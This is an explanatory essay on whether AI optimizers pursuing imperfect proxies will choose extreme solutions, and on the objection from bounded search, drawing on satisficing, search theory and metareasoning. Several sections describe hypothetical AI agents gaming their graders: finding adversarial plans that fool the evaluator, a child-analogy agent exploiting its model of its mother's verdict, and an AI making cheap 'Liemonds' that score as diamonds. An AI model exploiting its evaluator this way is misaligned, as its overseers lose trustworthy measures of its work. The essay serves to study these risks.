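# Bounded Search as an Objection to the Claim that AI Optimizers Choose Extreme Solutions

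## The argument that optimizers pick extreme solutions, and the objection from limited search

Designers of AI systems can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they pick something they can measure. For example, a video company wants its viewers to spend their time well but trains its recommendation program on clicks and minutes watched. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, call the measurable score the *proxy* and what the designers want the *true objective*. One of the field's best-known arguments is that a system that pushes a proxy high enough will end up with a strange, extreme solution that its designers would reject, because the options with the highest scores tend to be at the edges of what is possible.

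An obvious reply is that nobody compares all the options. A person planning a holiday looks at five or six places and books one, and a computer program also has limited time. If AI systems choose in roughly this way, a disastrous plan with a very high score can exist without any system ever finding it. This is the objection from bounded search. It matters because, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) note in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, a core argument for the danger of AI assumes that optimizing the world for a modified version of human values gives a world without value by the original standard.

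### Smiling faces and a flooded workplace

The argument is usually called *edge instantiation*, a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent's *option space* is all the actions or plans open to it, whether or not it considers them. Yudkowsky (2016) claims in *Edge instantiation* that, for most goals people might try to write down or teach, the highest-scoring option in that space will be a weird extreme from a human point of view.

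Yudkowsky's main example began as a real proposal. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough system would fill all the space it could reach with microscopic smiley faces. Matter is limited, so making as many smiles as possible requires making each one as small as possible. Maximizing the count therefore selects for tiny smiles every time. If the only problem were the vagueness of the word "smile", one would expect the system to pick a random smile-like thing, which might be harmless.

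The other example is the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, with about four buckets in mind, but the score they have written keeps rising with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron. Four thousand buckets then beat four, and the workplace floods. Suppose the designer foresees this and forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent can build other machines, moving less than 50 kilograms as it does so, and the machines do the flooding. Yudkowsky expects most patches to go this way: ban one extreme, and the new maximum sits on another. (A score that stops rising once the cauldron is full looks like the cure, though he argues that it isn't.)

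### Why a maximum tends to lie at an edge

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already argued in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people may care a great deal about one of those variables.

A simple example shows why an optimizer can choose an extreme solution. An agent has 100 hours to divide between two tasks, and its score is 3*a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are the hours spent on each. Moving an hour from the second task to the first always adds one point, so the best split is 100 hours on the first and none on the second. This would hold even if each hour on the second task were worth 2.99 points. Now suppose the designers wanted both tasks done, so that their true objective is closer to the product *a*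 × *b*. That product is zero at this split.

| Hours on *a* | Hours on *b* | Proxy, 3*a* + 2*b* | True objective, *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 60 | 40 | 260 | 2,400 |
| 90 | 10 | 290 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

The proxy is reasonable because it gives credit for both tasks. An agent that raises it from 250 to 260 does almost no damage, but gaining the last 10 points destroys all the value that remains.

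Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general version. In their model, a human values several attributes of the world, a shared limit on resources forces trade-offs among them, and a robot optimizes a proxy that includes only some of them. If the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the optimization would not yet have converged.

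Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worked example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, and the proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. As the robot optimizes the proxy, total value rises, flattens and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, an even balance gives 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. Maximizing the proxy gives about 7.1 on each of the two measured attributes and zero on the others, for a total of about 14.1. The loss is larger if attributes can fall below zero, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which it has no bound.

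Not every maximum lies at an edge, and Russell wrote only that optimizers "often" choose extremes. If the score in the hours example were 3√*a* + 2√*b*, so that each further hour on a task added less than the last, the best split would be about 69 hours and 31. But *b* gets hours only because the proxy includes it. Without the second term, *a* takes all 100 hours again, even with diminishing returns. The post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* grants Russell's point for cases where the optimizer drives some variables to unusual values, but finds it less obvious where they need only reach plausible ones. A more sceptical post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, argues that extremes are likely only when the agent knows its environment perfectly, which no real agent does. Uncertainty alone does not seem to be enough to prevent extremes, however. An agent that is unsure what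 the two tasks are worth, but expects 3 and 2 on average, gets the highest expected score from the same 100 hours and 0. To prefer a less extreme split, it would also have to dislike risk or have some reason to think that extreme allocations go wrong more often.

### What the argument needs

The argument is easier to assess after separating the claims inside it.

- The proxy differs from the true objective.
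- Somewhere in the option space the difference is large: some option scores very high on the proxy and is very bad in fact.
- The agent's search gets to such an option and picks it.

Hardly anyone disputes that proxies are imperfect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and more recently Cross and colleagues, support the further claim that proxies are badly wrong somewhere. Cross and colleagues model researchers who train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values. In the simplest version, the world has finitely many states, and the test limits the share of states on which agent and human may disagree. If humans regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic agent can pass the test when it is allowed to be wrong about even one state.

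They illustrate this with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Humans value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting in which the trains collide, 0. The agent agrees on the first three values but gives the collision 1.0. This proves only that such a proxy exists, not that training would be likely to produce one. The result also holds only as the agent's optimizing power grows without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot likewise keeps optimizing until it reaches the proxy's highest value, or keeps raising the proxy forever if there is none. In both papers, unlimited search is an assumption.

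The objection from bounded search denies that an optimizer considers every option open to it, and can accept the argument's other claims. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an article from an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment, distinguishes the policies that a programmer thinks of from the larger set that the AI searches. Its example is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2009 that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing what it perceives, and who expected this to lead to art and science. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI would score higher by building a device that encrypts long strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key, so that what looked like noise suddenly compresses. Schmidhuber had not considered this policy, and the article assumes that the AI would. But an AI, like a programmer, may think of far fewer options than are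 open to it.

### Argmax, proposals and bits

Mathematicians write *argmax* for the option with the highest score among all options. An idealized agent picks the argmax. This idealization is convenient because one can predict the agent's choice from the scores alone, without knowing how it thinks. A real agent has to come up with options before it can score them. Its *proposal distribution* gives the probability that it will think of each option.

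The simplest model of limited search built on this idea is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the agent draws *n* options from the proposal distribution, scores each on the proxy, and picks the one with the highest score. In the hours example, an agent whose proposals range evenly from 0 to 100 hours on task *a* will, with only ten draws, pick about 91 hours on average, which is well into the harmful range. An agent whose proposals range only from 40 to 60 hours never goes past 60, even with a million draws.

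Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures the strength of a search in *bits of optimization*. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the fraction of all possible outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it achieved. Reaching the best half of outcomes takes 1 bit, and reaching the best 1,024th takes 10. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) gives 20 bits for hitting a one-in-a-million target. Best-of-*n* supplies about log₂(*n*) bits, because the best of *n* draws typically falls in about the top 1/*n* of the distribution. So 1,024 samples give about 10 bits, and another 10 bits take 1,024 times as many samples.

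The number of bits depends heavily on the baseline. As Yudkowsky notes in the same essay, almost no random arrangement of the atoms in a Toyota Corolla would be a car, so a Corolla represents an enormous number of bits. But a Corolla is an ordinary object, so bits counted from random arrangements can't show how strange a solution is. Counting from an agent's proposal distribution comes closer, because it measures how hard the agent has selected among the things it would normally think of.

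The measure also leaves out the resources used in searching. One reader objected under *Optimization* that if nobody counts evaluations, time or resources, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky had suggested dividing by the resources used if the aim is to measure intelligence. Anyone predicting whether an agent will reach an extreme solution has to count those resources too, because the agent or its owner must supply them.

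### Two forms of the objection

Some critics say that the agent stops searching early, which in best-of-*n* terms means that *n* is small. Thinking takes time and energy, and past some point a better plan isn't worth the further search, so a sensible agent takes one that is good enough. Economists call this *satisficing*.

Others say that the agent considers only familiar kinds of plan. A system that learned to act from past cases has learned which plans to propose as well as how to judge them, and it hasn't learned to propose turning the universe into smiley faces. In this form of the objection, the proposal distribution is narrow, but *n* may be any size. The forms are independent, since an agent could search for a very long time among ordinary plans, or consider only three plans, one of them bizarre.

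The two sides partly agree. Yudkowsky holds that edge instantiation is much less severe for agents that are not advanced, and he warns that a system could look well-behaved for years and then change when it gains the ability to search more widely. One of the few possible solutions he lists is to build powerful agents that are limited optimizers at every stage of their thinking. Cross and colleagues also recommend such designs, including an agent that picks at random from the best few percent of its options instead of taking the top one. The bounded-search critics can be read as saying that this solution takes little or no extra work, because every agent anyone could build is a limited optimizer. Yudkowsky thinks it is a hard engineering problem that nobody has solved.

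Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a more capable agent would find it worthwhile to search further, and whether its proposals would range more widely or stay near what it learned. The outcome also depends on how far from ordinary cases the proxy starts to fail. In the table above, an agent can stop at 60 hours and do little harm, but if a proxy had a bad error close to ordinary cases, even an agent that searched very little would run into it.

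It also matters whether an unfamiliar plan has no chance of coming up or only a small one. One of the optimizers that Cross and colleagues describe starts with a probability for each state, multiplies it by *e* raised to the power *k* times the state's score, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Here *k* stands for optimizing power. In the railway junction example, if all four settings start out equally likely, the agent causes a collision about 70% of the time at *k* = 10. If the collision instead starts at one in a million and the other settings share the rest equally, its probability at *k* = 10 is still only about seven in a million, and the expected value to humans has risen from 0.67 to 0.87. The collision becomes more likely than the best setting only when *k* reaches about 127. It never would if its starting probability were zero, but Cross and colleagues assume that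 every state has some chance at the start.

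## The case that a rational agent stops searching early

Thinking uses time and computing power, so critics of edge instantiation can claim more than that real agents are limited. They can argue that smarter systems will still limit their searches, because even a perfectly rational agent would stop early if thinking used resources.

### Simon's satisficer

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. Economists of his time described an "economic man" who knows his options, can work out what will follow from each, and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) saw no evidence that people do, or can, perform these calculations in choices of any complexity.

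Herbert Simon proposed a simpler procedure, which he later named satisficing. The agent examines its options one at a time and takes the first that meets its standard for what is satisfactory. In one of his examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers come in one after another, and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. The seller accepts an offer of $16,000 and stops searching, even though someone else might be willing to pay $25,000.

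Simon also tried the idea on chess. He estimated that from the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves (eight by each player). A player who looks for a clearly won position, and then checks whether a particular move leads there, has far less to examine, because the player doesn't need to know whether that move is the best one. In the two positions Simon tried, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

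*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the drawbacks of satisficing with a traveler booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants a hotel within five miles that has at least three stars, serves a continental breakfast, and charges less than $150. She books the first room that qualifies. She therefore treats a room at $149 and a room at $1 as equally good, and she ignores anything that isn't on her list, such as a rewards program.

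When an agent's proxy is imperfect, stopping at the first acceptable option is safer than maximizing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot gained by stripping away whatever its proxy left out, but the traveler gains nothing that way. She takes the first room that meets her standards, so the things she forgot to list will usually be about as good as they are in other qualifying rooms. This protection depends on her standards being ordinary. If she insisted on a five-star room for $10, the only rooms left might be ones with something badly wrong with them.

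### When stopping is the best policy

Simon presented satisficing as what an agent does when it can't work out the best choice. But stopping early can also be the best choice, once the agent accounts for the time and money that searching takes. The economist George Stigler built a theory of search on this idea in 1961, using the example of a used-car buyer, who should keep looking until the expected gain from another look equals its cost.

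A small calculation gives the exact rule. Let the options have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let each look at a new option cost *c*. The agent can look as often as it likes and keep the best option it has found, whose score is *z*. Another look will beat *z* with probability 1 − *z*, and when it does, the improvement will average half of 1 − *z*. The expected gain is therefore (1 − *z*)²/2. Looking again is worthwhile as long as this is more than *c*, and the two are equal when

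*z* = 1 − √(2*c*).

Economists call this value the *reservation price*. The agent should take the first option that scores above it. If each look lowers the agent's payoff by 0.005, the reservation price is 0.90. One option in ten scores higher than that, so the agent needs 10 looks on average. If each look lowers the payoff by only 0.00005, the reservation price is 0.99 and the agent needs 100 looks on average.

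The table gives the average payoff, after paying for the search, of agents that use different standards.

| Standard | Average number of looks | Payoff if a look costs 0.005 | Payoff if a look costs 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | −4.00 | 0.95 |

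When each look subtracts 0.005 from the payoff, an agent that accepts only scores of 0.99 or higher does worse on average than one that accepts anything above 0.5. The edge instantiation argument assumes an agent that holds out for the argmax, a score of exactly 1. In this example, that agent is irrational because it would search forever and never act.

The result holds even when the options differ. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined Pandora facing closed boxes, each with its own opening fee, delay and range of possible rewards. She may open as many as she likes, but she can keep only one reward. Weitzman proved that she should work out a reservation price for each box separately, open the boxes in order from the highest price to the lowest, and stop as soon as her best reward so far is above the reservation price of every box still closed.

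In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) complained that Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization." Simon had himself worked out an optimal rule for the house seller in the appendix to his 1955 paper. The seller should set today's acceptance price equal to the price he can expect to get if he doesn't sell today. But to calculate that, he needs to know how likely every possible offer is on every later day. Simon expected a real seller to start with a high price, watch what offers come in, and adjust. In the lecture, he allowed that an agent that keeps adjusting its standard this way might, in the long run, choose as the optimal rule would. The critics can use either version, because the agent stops well short of the argmax whether it calculates its stopping point or finds it by trial and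 error.

### Deciding whether to think further

The house seller knows what an offer is worth as soon as he hears it. An agent choosing between plans often doesn't know how good the plans in front of it are, but it can find out more by thinking. AI researchers call the problem of choosing what to think about, and when to stop, *rational metareasoning*. Its central quantity is the *value of computation*, which comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing a computation and continuing optimally after it, minus the cost of the computations. The agent should keep thinking while some computation has a positive value, and act when none does.

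*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) studies a case simple enough to follow by hand. An agent has to choose between a familiar plan, whose value it knows, and a new plan, which is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. At the start, the agent considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for the new plan. It can run simulations of the new plan, each of which subtracts *c* from the value it ends up with. After *s* successes and *f* failures, its estimate of the success rate is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2).

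Suppose the familiar plan is worth 0.65, and the agent has simulated the new plan three times, with two successes and one failure. It estimates the new plan's value at 3/5, or 0.60, so it would choose the familiar plan if it acted now. Should it run a fourth simulation?

- With probability 0.60 the simulation succeeds. The estimate rises to 4/6, or about 0.667, and the agent switches to the new plan and gains about 0.017.
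- With probability 0.40 the simulation fails. The estimate drops to 0.50, the agent stays with the familiar plan, and it gains nothing.

The expected gain is 0.60 × 0.0167, or 0.01. The agent should run the simulation if running it would lose the agent less than that, and otherwise take the familiar plan. A failure would teach the agent something about the new plan but add nothing to the value of the computation, because the agent would have taken the familiar plan anyway.

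But an agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. If the familiar plan is worth 0.70, no single simulation can change the agent's choice, because even a success only raises the estimate to 0.667. The agent would therefore stop, however little computation a simulation takes. Two successes in a row, though, would raise the estimate to 5/7, or about 0.714, and they have a probability of 0.4. Trying for them is worthwhile if each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by less than about 0.0036. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal rule continues whenever the one-step rule does. The reverse is not true, and they describe the one-step rule as often stopping far too early. A system with a short-sighted stopping rule will therefore search even less than is optimal. This helps the critics' case, at least until somebody improves the rule.

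Hay and colleagues also prove limits on how much an optimal agent thinks. The average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information (what the agent would gain by learning the true value of every option for free) divided by *c*, the cost of one computation. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and *c* is 0.005, the average is at most 200. The choice between a familiar and a new plan also has a strict maximum of 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, which is 47 at the same cost. Not every problem has a strict maximum. If the familiar plan succeeds half the time and the new one succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, successes and failures can keep cancelling out, so an optimal agent could simulate for a very long time, though this is unlikely.

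Russell and Wefald applied these ideas to a program that plays Othello, and Hay and colleagues report that their stopping and selection rules beat a standard method for guiding search in Go.

Psychologists have applied the same reasoning to people. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose to understand human thinking as the optimal use of limited computational resources, and argue that this can reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. A mental shortcut that sometimes gives a wrong answer may still be the best method for a brain with many other things to do. Rahnev (2020) objects in a reply, *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, that the proposal is a method for building models, and that it sometimes turns into a claim that people really are resource-rational. The objection also applies to AI, because a proof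 that an ideal agent would stop early doesn't show that any particular system does, or that it stops at the right point.

### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. In the example above, the agent had to do some arithmetic to decide whether to run one simulation, and in realistic problems the arithmetic can be much harder than the simulation. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* warns that choosing what to compute may take an extremely large amount of computation. This raises the question of whether the agent should first work out if making that choice is worth the computation.

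Thorstad calls this the regress problem and illustrates it with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. At the lowest level, the options are amounts of money. But the person also has to choose how to decide on an amount, so the next level adds methods of deciding. The level after that adds ways of choosing between methods, and so on without end. There may then be no complete description of the person's problem, and perhaps nothing that it would be rational for them to do. This is a difficulty for the strong form of the objection, which claims that stopping early is optimal. That claim has no definite meaning if "optimal" has none once the effort of deciding is included.

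One type of answer follows the levels upward until the problem stops changing, which can take infinitely many steps, and looks for the best choice there. Thorstad doubts that this describes any agent with limited abilities. The philosopher Jon Elster gave the more practical answer that the agent should stop deliberating at some level and do something satisfactory. Thorstad replies that an agent acting without deliberation is not guaranteed to do something satisfactory. A satisficer also needs a standard, an order in which to look at options, and a way of adjusting the standard, and it could deliberate about each of these.

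Thorstad's own solution is to treat the levels as separate problems, so that no one has to solve them all at once. Each level has its own options, and an agent is rational at that level if it takes the best one. People face only the first few levels, because they can't deliberate at the higher ones, and at the twelfth level the best option may well be to do nothing. His example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. On Thorstad's view their answer is irrational, but their policy of usually trusting quick answers may be rational, since checking every one would take too much effort.

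This is probably enough to save the objection from the regress. An AI system doesn't have to reason through every level itself, because its designers can do part of that reasoning in advance. Russell and Wefald showed how to work out parts of the metareasoning beforehand, so that the system can estimate the effect of a computation quickly while it runs. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, had also analyzed when reasoning about reasoning is worth the resources it uses. Training can have the same effect as this advance work if it favors systems that stop at about the right time.

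However, Thorstad's solution also makes the objection less reassuring. If the levels are separate, an agent can search for exactly as long as it should and still choose a terrible plan, and safety depends on the plan.

Thorstad also rejects the idea that a merely satisfactory action is rational when a better one takes no extra effort or risk. The philosopher Michael Slote imagined a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price because it is good enough for her, although she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad finds it hard to see how she can rationally turn down free money. Unlike her, an agent that satisfices only because searching takes time and effort would prefer the extreme option to the one it took, and would take the extreme option if somebody pointed it out.

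### What happens when thinking gets cheaper

The reservation rule supports the critics' case, but it also implies that an agent should search further when computation becomes cheaper or more is at stake. If every option is worth *S* times as much and the cost of a look stays at *c*, the reservation price, on the old scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − √(2*c*/*S*). Raising the stakes a hundredfold therefore has the same effect as dividing *c* by 100. In the table, either change moves the best standard from 0.90 to 0.99. An agent that searches very little when it answers a customer's question may be right to search for a long time when it plans a company's strategy.

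How much further the agent searches depends on how the scores are spread. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering the cost of a look has a modest effect. An agent that accepts the top tenth of options applies about 3.3 bits of optimization, and one that accepts the top hundredth applies about 6.6. The cost of a look would have to fall from 0.005 to about half a trillionth, a factor of roughly ten billion, before it was worth holding out for the top millionth, which is about 20 bits. Critics could reasonably cite this case in support of their objection.

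But the even spread favors the critics' argument because no option can score above 1, so an agent that already has 0.90 can gain little by continuing. Suppose instead that scores have no upper limit, and that one option in 100 scores above 10, one in 10,000 scores above 100, and so on. The same calculation then gives a reservation price of 1/*c*. If the cost of a look, *c*, is 0.1, the agent holds out for a score of 10, which takes 100 looks on average. If *c* is 0.001, it holds out for 1,000, which takes a million. Dividing *c* by 100 therefore multiplies the average number of looks by 10,000, compared with 10 in the earlier example.

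Language models that reason step by step before they answer face this trade-off directly, since every step takes time and money. A model that followed the value of computation would think only briefly about easy questions and give up quickly on hopeless ones, because more thought wouldn't change its answer. It would think longer about questions where its answer could still change, and longest where a mistake would also be serious. A model thinks too long if it keeps checking an answer that no further check could change, and too little if it drops a promising approach because the next step alone isn't worth taking, as the one-step rule does.

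Training isn't guaranteed to produce this behavior. If developers reward a model for correct answers and ignore how long it took, training doesn't penalize further reasoning. With no penalty, the reservation rule sets the standard at the highest possible score, so the model would learn to reason until it reached whatever limit its developers had set. Many developers also let users choose how much a model reasons, so the stopping rule depends partly on a setting that a person can turn up.

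A satisficer with a fixed standard wouldn't respond to any of this. If it takes the first option above 0.90, it will look at about ten options however easy searching becomes. (A satisficer may also decide that building a maximizer is good enough, which is a separate worry.) But in Simon's account, an agent's standard rises when it finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it finds few. A more capable agent finds good options more easily, so its standard should rise even if it never calculates anything. Simon also noted that an agent that finds nothing satisfactory can widen the range of options it considers, and that persistent agents do this more and lower their standards less. A persistent agent with a hard target is therefore likely to consider plans it would normally never think of.

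Weitzman's analysis also shows, more surprisingly, that even an agent that wants to finish quickly may do best to start with a risky option rather than a safe one. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop either or both of two production processes, and will use only the better one. The first costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes two periods, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10 percent per period, developing only the first is worth 55.5 and developing only the second is worth 19.7. The best plan is still to start with the second, which is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the first. The department can stop if the second process succeeds and can still develop the first if it fails. Weitzman concludes that options with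 a low probability of a high payoff are prime candidates for early investigation.

Pandora can take risks because she sees the reward in a box before she decides whether to keep it, so a bad reward costs her only the opening fee. An agent with an imperfect proxy sees only the proxy score. It will reject a risky option that scores badly, but it will keep a bad one that scores well because of an error in the proxy.

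The same reasoning shows how good an extreme plan has to be before a rational agent would search for it. Suppose the scores of an agent's ordinary plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one plan in every million is extreme, with a score of *R*. Even an agent that already has the best ordinary plan should keep searching if *R* − 1, divided by a million, is more than the score it loses by examining another plan. If it loses 0.005 per plan, *R* has to be above 5,001. If it loses 0.00005, *R* only has to be above 51. An extreme plan twice as good as the best ordinary one would not be worth searching for in either case, and here the critics are right. But some proxies have no natural ceiling. Yudkowsky's smile-maximizer would get far more than 5,001 times as many smiles from microscopic faces as from human ones, and if it knew that one plan in a million worked like this, it would be rational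 for it to examine a million plans.

However, such plans prolong the search only if the agent expects them to exist. The reservation price depends on what the agent believes about the options it hasn't seen. An agent that has only seen plans scoring between 0 and 1 has no particular reason to think the next one might score 5,001, so it would stop after about ten looks.

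## The case that learned agents only consider familiar kinds of plan

An agent's past experience affects both how long it searches and which plans it considers. Some critics of edge instantiation therefore expect a trained agent to consider only familiar kinds of plan, however long it searches.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the case in detail in 2022. He and Quintin Pope had developed shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of learned influences on its decisions. Each influence is strong in some situations and weak in others, and the agent has no single score it tries to maximize.

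### Grading every possible plan

Many proposals for safe AI divide the work between an actor, which comes up with plans, and a grader, which scores them. Suppose the goal is to make diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. An ideal actor finds the plan with the highest grade. That plan could be an excellent way to make diamonds, but it could also be an *adversarial input*, a plan that scores highly because the grader badly overestimates it.

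Turner argues that an actor built to get high grades has a strong incentive to search for adversarial inputs, and an enormous space to search. An agent that can take ten different actions at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans of 100 steps. Even if the grader were a group of very capable people who thought about the plan for 5,000 years before writing down a number, Turner expects that some long series of actions would damage their judgment and get them to write down a huge number. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

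Turner doesn't think simple goals help. He argues that a superintelligent actor would find the flaws in a grader for planting flowers or moving one strawberry, just as it would in a grader for human values. He thinks this suggests that the actor-and-grader design causes the problem, since otherwise the simple goals should be easier.

One reader pointed out that no plan can fool a grader that gives a score of 1 to a single exact way of sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum, and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed, and limited his claim to cases where the designers want a plan they couldn't have written out themselves, which are the cases where an advanced AI would be most useful.

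Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this, but Turner, unlike him, denies that a capable agent has to work like the actor.

### The child who cares about work and the child who cares about his mother's verdict

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the boy value-child in the first case and evaluation-child in the second.

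For a while they act alike. Evaluation-child plans his day by imagining what his mother would think of each plan, and mostly she would like him to study. But she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates time near the gym teacher a little too highly, and as the boy gets smarter he starts spending more time near the teacher. Much later he discovers that if he writes a certain string of scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of his mother returns a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He wants only high scores, so he has no reason not to do it.

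Value-child has no reason to write the scribbles, because writing them isn't hard work. On his first day, his friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream through math class, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He compares and judges plans to find a way of working hard, whereas any hard work evaluation-child does is meant to get a good judgment.

Turner grants that value-child can still go wrong. A reader suggested that the boy might learn some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that the boy could make such a mistake. Parts of an agent can also mislead each other. A person's taste for luxury might lead them to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how much the purchase would help the economy, which appeals to their altruism. Turner claims only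 that value-child isn't searching for plans that fool him, so he should run into far fewer of them.

Turner thinks small errors in an agent's values, such as value-child having a slightly wrong idea of hard work, matter much less than the edge instantiation argument implies. He gives the example of two students, one who cares a bit more about grades and one who cares a bit more about learning. Both will probably get good grades and learn a lot. This seems right for students, but the two act alike because most of the ways they can get good grades involve learning. If they could both alter the school's records, the small difference in their values would matter a great deal.

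Another critic argued that planning against a score is useful, so people will build it into AI systems or the systems will learn it, and that nobody has a safe substitute that works as well. Turner answered that he doesn't want to avoid planning, only to avoid making a grader's output the goal. He also admitted that he has no way to get the benefits of search without the risks, and that a powerful value-child with bad values would kill people.

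### Choosing what to think about

Turner's argument about search resembles rational metareasoning, applied to an agent that can predict the results of its own thinking. Suppose the agent wants diamonds. It could spend an hour improving its method of making them or simulating a hostile superintelligence that would try to talk it into something. It predicts that the simulation would leave it fooled and with no extra diamonds, so it works on its method. The agent leaves a large part of the option space unsearched because doing so serves its own goal, without a designer having to forbid the search.

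Vivek Hebbar, another researcher, suggested treating "search through all plans and take the one I rate highest" as a plan that the agent can rate. An agent that knows its ratings are unreliable for strange plans will give this plan a low rating and not carry it out.

Some people worry that an AI that gives up argmax would lose in competition with one that doesn't. Turner thinks the argmax agent would be less competitive, because it uses computing power to generate tricks against its own grader and then more to defend the grader from them. But a wider search also finds more good plans, which might make up for the extra computation. Which effect is larger depends on how the good plans and the tricks are distributed, and Turner doesn't estimate this.

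He sketched a program for his kind of agent and warned that it leaves out a lot. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. It thinks of five modifications, adopts one that it expects to lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it can't find an improvement. It never compares all possible plans.

However, a search made up entirely of familiar steps can still end at an extreme if the score keeps rising along the way. Suppose the agent that divides 100 hours between two tasks starts with 50 hours on each and considers moving only one hour at a time. Each move to the first task raises its score, so after 50 moves it reaches 100 and 0. To avoid this, Turner's agent would have to notice that it was leaving the region where its judgment is reliable, and the program doesn't show how it would.

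### Diamonds and Liemonds

A long online exchange between a critic and a defender of Turner's view is about the same problem. It began when someone asked why an AI's safety has to withstand a determined attacker if nobody is attacking. The critic answered that the AI's own planner is the attacker. In a typical design, one neural network proposes actions, another predicts their results, and a third, the value function, scores those results. If the value function gives some bad outcome a very high score, the planner will tend to find that outcome because it searches for high scores.

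The critic's example is an AI that is meant to make diamonds. Its value function also gives full marks to "Liemonds", which are fakes that are much cheaper to make. The AI is deciding what to think about next:

- simulating other superintelligences, which might be hostile
- researching how to make diamonds
- researching how to make Liemonds

The AI sees that the simulation might trick it, so it rules that out, as Turner predicts. Then it notices that it could make far more Liemonds than diamonds with the same resources, and it chooses Liemonds. From its own point of view nothing has gone wrong, so thinking about its own thinking doesn't protect it.

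The defender replied that the critic had not explained why the agent would consider researching Liemonds. In training, the agent was rewarded for diamonds, so it learned plans that lead to diamonds, such as studying geology or visiting jewelry stores. Making Liemonds takes a different process, and nobody makes them by accident while trying to make diamonds. The agent would gladly accept a Liemond if someone handed it one, but it would set out to make them only if it were looking for whatever its value function scores highest, and the defender denied that this is what the agent wants. The value function helps the agent choose, much as the sense of having earned a million dollars helps people notice that they have, though few people try to produce that feeling without the money.

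The critic took this to mean that the planner's blind spots cover the flaws in the value function, a lucky coincidence that would have to hold in new situations as well as in training. If there are 1,000 needles in a haystack and the blind spots hide 995 of them, a good optimizer will still find one of the other five. The defender answered that every effective planner ignores almost all possible plans, and that the mix of plans it considers improves with practice, because an agent that learns where to find diamonds spends more time near diamonds.

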